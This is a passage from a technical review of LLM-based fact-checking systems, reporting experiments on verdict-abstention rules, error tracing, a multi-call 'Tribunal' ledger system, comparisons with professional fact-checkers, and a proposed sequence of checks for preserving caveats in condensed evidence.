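An exact quotation can still omit a qualifier. The Czech and Slovak study prompted its models to avoid whole sentences where possible, which is a poor rule for evidence that depends on conditions. "Halves the risk of stroke" would pass the string match even if the sentence went on "in patients over 65". People also disagree about which passage is the shortest sufficient one. Two annotators' selections had an average overlap of only 48 on a scale from 0 to 100. Keeping the whole sentence and some of the text around it, as Chen and colleagues did, adds a few words but avoids having to choose the shortest sufficient passage.

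### Rules that withhold a verdict

A program can also reject a verdict that doesn't fit the evidence. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček and colleagues tested four rules for this on their system with a nine-billion-parameter reader model. The model records whether each passage supports or refutes the claim, along with its confidence in that judgment. If the verdict breaks a rule, the program replaces it with "not enough information". The table gives the results for 293 claims checked against small collections of annotated evidence.

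| Rule | What it requires | Wrong verdicts removed | Correct verdicts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stance alignment | At least one passage that the model marked the same way as its verdict, with confidence of 0.6 or more | 6 | 3 |
| Coverage | For "supported", a report by the model that the evidence addresses the whole claim | 0 | 0 |
| Conflict declaration | The label "conflicting" if passages point both ways, and only then | 5 | 0 |
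| Attribution review | For claims with words such as "said", a second model call confirming who said what and when | 3 | 7 |

"Coverage" here means how much of the claim the evidence addresses, which is different from how much of the evidence a summary keeps.

The rules replaced 14 wrong verdicts and 10 correct ones with abstentions. Abstaining was the right answer for only five of the 14, so the total number of correct verdicts fell from 220 to 215. That count treats a wrong abstention as just as bad as a false "supported", though many fact-checkers would prefer the abstention.

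Attribution review caused most of the damage because a simple list of verbs triggered it. One claim was about when Milwaukee County had "declared" its first coronavirus case, and another was that 35% of revenue "goes to states". The program treated both as claims about what someone had said. The other three rules together removed 11 wrong verdicts and three correct ones without any extra model calls.

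Abstaining can also waste useful information. For the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions, the reader model found the right passage, marked it as refuting the claim and explained why, but then gave "supported" as its verdict. Stance alignment detected the contradiction but could only replace the verdict with "not enough information". Taking the verdict from the passage marks would have given the right answer in all five cases of this kind. In a separate test of ten models, it would have done so in 19 of 27 such cases.

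The same test shows that the rules' effect depends on the model. Without attribution review, the rules removed 114 verdicts across the ten models, 57 of them correct. The net effect ranged from four more correct verdicts for one model to 15 fewer for another, which often labeled the evidence as addressing too little of the claim. Developers should therefore record verdicts before and after applying the rules, and do so again whenever the model changes.

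These rules check a verdict only against the text the reader model received, so a "supported" verdict based on the successful stroke trial alone could pass all of them. The conflict rule helps only when the condensed text keeps evidence from both sides.

### Where the errors came from

Pavlíček and colleagues also traced the annotated evidence through the system to see where it disappeared. The next table covers errors on claims with annotated evidence when the system ran one search per claim.

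| What happened | Small collections | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence was not in the collection | 0 | 37 |
| The search did not find it | 0 | 28 |
| The search found it, but selection dropped some of it | 2 | 3 |
| The software failed | 4 | 2 |
| The evidence arrived, but the verdict was wrong | 56 | 20 |
| Total | 62 | 90 |

When the evidence was easy to find, nearly all the errors came from judging it, counting those caused by the rules. With the full collections, most came from missing evidence or from the search. Selection, the only condensation step in this system, accounted for five of the 152 errors.

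That number probably understates the loss. The trace follows only the evidence that annotators recorded, so it can't detect the loss of a caveat they overlooked. For AVeriTeC claims in the full collections, evidence counted as complete if it included one passage from each cited web page, even if that passage lacked the important sentence.

Searching more did not solve the problem. The researchers tried several search controllers, which are programs that decide what to look for next and when to stop. With the small collections, these used two to nine times as many model calls as a single search and did not consistently help. The worst controller, which planned a chain of questions in which each answer fed the next, lowered accuracy by 14 to 23 percentage points, partly because it often failed to complete the task. In a test on 714 further claims with all of Wikipedia to search, an agent that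 chose its own searches used about nine calls per claim and was 1.5 points less accurate than a single search (95% confidence interval from 5.2 lower to 2.1 higher). All of these tests used one small model, and a stronger one might plan its searches better.

### Carrying caveats forward

A caveat can reach the reader model and still have no effect on the verdict. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* by Pavlíček and colleagues describes a Tribunal, a system in which several model calls build a ledger, or list of verified findings.

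1. One call looks for the strongest case that the evidence supports. Another looks for counter-evidence, missing qualifiers and errors of context. Both must quote the evidence for each finding.
2. A program checks the quotations with the string match.
3. A third call, the auditor, judges what each quotation establishes without knowing what the first two calls concluded from it. It also assesses every passage nobody quoted, and records any caveat.
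4. The program adds a finding to the ledger if the auditor reaches the same conclusion, the finding applies to the same people, time and quantity as the claim, and no other rule blocks it.
5. The program derives the verdict from the ledger. Findings on both sides mean "conflicting evidence", and an empty ledger means that the system abstains.
6. A last call explains the verdict, with an instruction to preserve the caveats.

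Requiring the auditor to assess every passage provides another chance to catch an overlooked caveat. The researchers did not separately measure the effect of this requirement or of the instruction in the last step.

They tested the system on 300 AVeriTeC claims, mixing the annotated evidence for each claim with passages about other claims. There was no search, so every method had the same evidence.

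| Method | Correct, all 300 claims | Correct, 45 conflicting claims | Tokens per claim | Seconds per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reading, 9 billion parameters | 186 | 7 | 3,754 | 46 |
| One reading, 27 billion parameters | 156 | 1 | 3,824 | 123 |
| Majority of five readings, 9 billion | 196 | 6 | 18,678 | 192 |
| Tribunal, 9 billion | 164 | 0 | 17,244 | 111 |

The Tribunal did worse than one reading by the same model, mainly because it abstained on 132 claims. It was more useful as a second opinion. Using its verdict where it gave one, and the single reading where it abstained, produced 195 correct verdicts. This used about 21,000 tokens per claim and improved the results no more than asking the small model five times. A reviewer can inspect the ledger, but its reasoning can be wrong even when the verdict is right. In an earlier experiment, the Tribunal corrected three verdicts, but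 the researchers found the reasoning unsound in two of them.

The results for conflicting claims are the most disappointing for preserving context. None of the six versions of the Tribunal labelled any of the 45 correctly, and only two of their 958 verdicts were "conflicting evidence". The ledger's strict entry rules may be one reason. In the stroke example, the auditor should note that the successful trial covered only patients over 65 with high blood pressure. Its instructions then prevent that trial from counting as support for a claim about everyone. If only the second trial enters the ledger, the verdict is "refuted", and the first trial is at best a caveat in the explanation.

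A strict rule can also block a correct finding. For the claim that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's GDP, the evidence gave figures of 10%, 10.9% and 8.2%. Three of the models correctly answered "refuted" in a single reading. But every version of the Tribunal abstained, because one rule required the claim to state the period of a numerical comparison, and this claim gave no date.

Larger models did not help in this experiment. The 27-billion-parameter model answered "not enough information" for 151 claims, compared with 93 for the smaller one. When it decided, it was right slightly more often (81% against 75%). One claim named two men who had gone to prison for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the prison sentences but did not name the men, so the larger model abstained, while the smaller one accepted the claim, as the annotators had. The researchers had developed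 the prompts with the smaller model, compressed all the models to four bits per parameter and switched off their reasoning, so the results don't show that today's largest models would do worse.

Within the Tribunal, the choice of auditor mattered most. Two versions with the same auditor reached the same outcome on 85% to 95% of the claims, even when different models had proposed the findings. A developer who can afford only one strong model should use it as the auditor, after testing how often it abstains on the kind of evidence the system will handle.

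### Comparing a system with professionals

Benchmarks mostly contain old claims, for which plenty of evidence already exists. Arya and colleagues also tested their system, RealTiCheck, on 174 claims less than 24 hours old. They hired seven professional fact-checkers for six days and compared their verdicts with the system's, based on the evidence available at the time.

RealTiCheck labels a claim as supported when the share of supporting evidence reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 75%, the professionals agreed with 88% of those labels. A threshold of 25% gave a better balance between finding supported claims and avoiding false positives, with an F1 of 0.83. F1 reached 0.87 on claims where the professionals were unanimous. Those were probably the easier claims, and missing context is more likely to matter when experts disagree.

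A threshold on its own handles conflicting evidence poorly. Suppose a search finds one article about each of the two stroke trials. Half of the evidence supports the claim, so the system would accept it at a threshold of 25% and reject it at 75%. Repeated coverage of the successful trial could raise the share of supporting evidence above both thresholds. Grouping articles that rely on the same source before counting them would reduce this problem.

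Agreement with experts also doesn't show whether a system preserved the context they would want. To measure that, researchers would have to ask experts to judge some claims from the full documents and others from the shortened evidence, then compare the results. The experiment could also record which missing facts changed the experts' judgments, and those facts would make a good test set for omission detectors.

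### An order of checks for one claim

The sequence below combines methods from separate studies, and nobody has tested it as a whole. It runs roughly from least to most resource-intensive. Suppose the claim is "The drug halves the risk of stroke", the summary keeps only the result of the successful trial, and the reader model has answered "supported".

1. Save the full evidence set and check every quotation with a string match. This needs no model calls. The figures match the trial report, so the summary passes.
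2. Compare the verdict with the model's own marks for each passage. If they disagree, run the judgement again before abstaining. Here they agree.
3. Run an entailment check on each sentence of the summary, which can cost a small fraction of a cent. The summary passes again, because its only sentence is true.
4. Give the reader model the full evidence set, if it fits, and ask for a new verdict. This takes one call with a long input. The model can now read about the second trial and should answer "conflicting evidence". The change flags the summary, whereas an unchanged verdict would have proved little. A developer who hosts the model could also calculate SELD from the same two readings.
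5. Have a model list the important facts in the full evidence set and check the summary for each one. The list should include the age limit and the second trial, and the program can add both to the summary before asking for another verdict. This is the most expensive automatic check on the list, and on clinical notes it still missed most of the planted omissions.
6. Show a person the verdict, the missing facts and the source sentences behind them, with links to the trial reports.

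The summary passed the first three checks even though it lacked three of the four relevant findings. A pass on those checks therefore doesn't justify skipping the fourth and fifth, especially for claims about health or claims where one side has only one source. If the budget doesn't cover the later checks for every claim, the system can reserve them for these two kinds.

People should also review a random sample of the claims that no check flagged, starting from the full evidence set. If they found a harmful omission in three of 30 claims, the estimated rate would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 27%. A larger sample would narrow that range, and reviewers could use the omissions they found to identify which earlier checks needed work.
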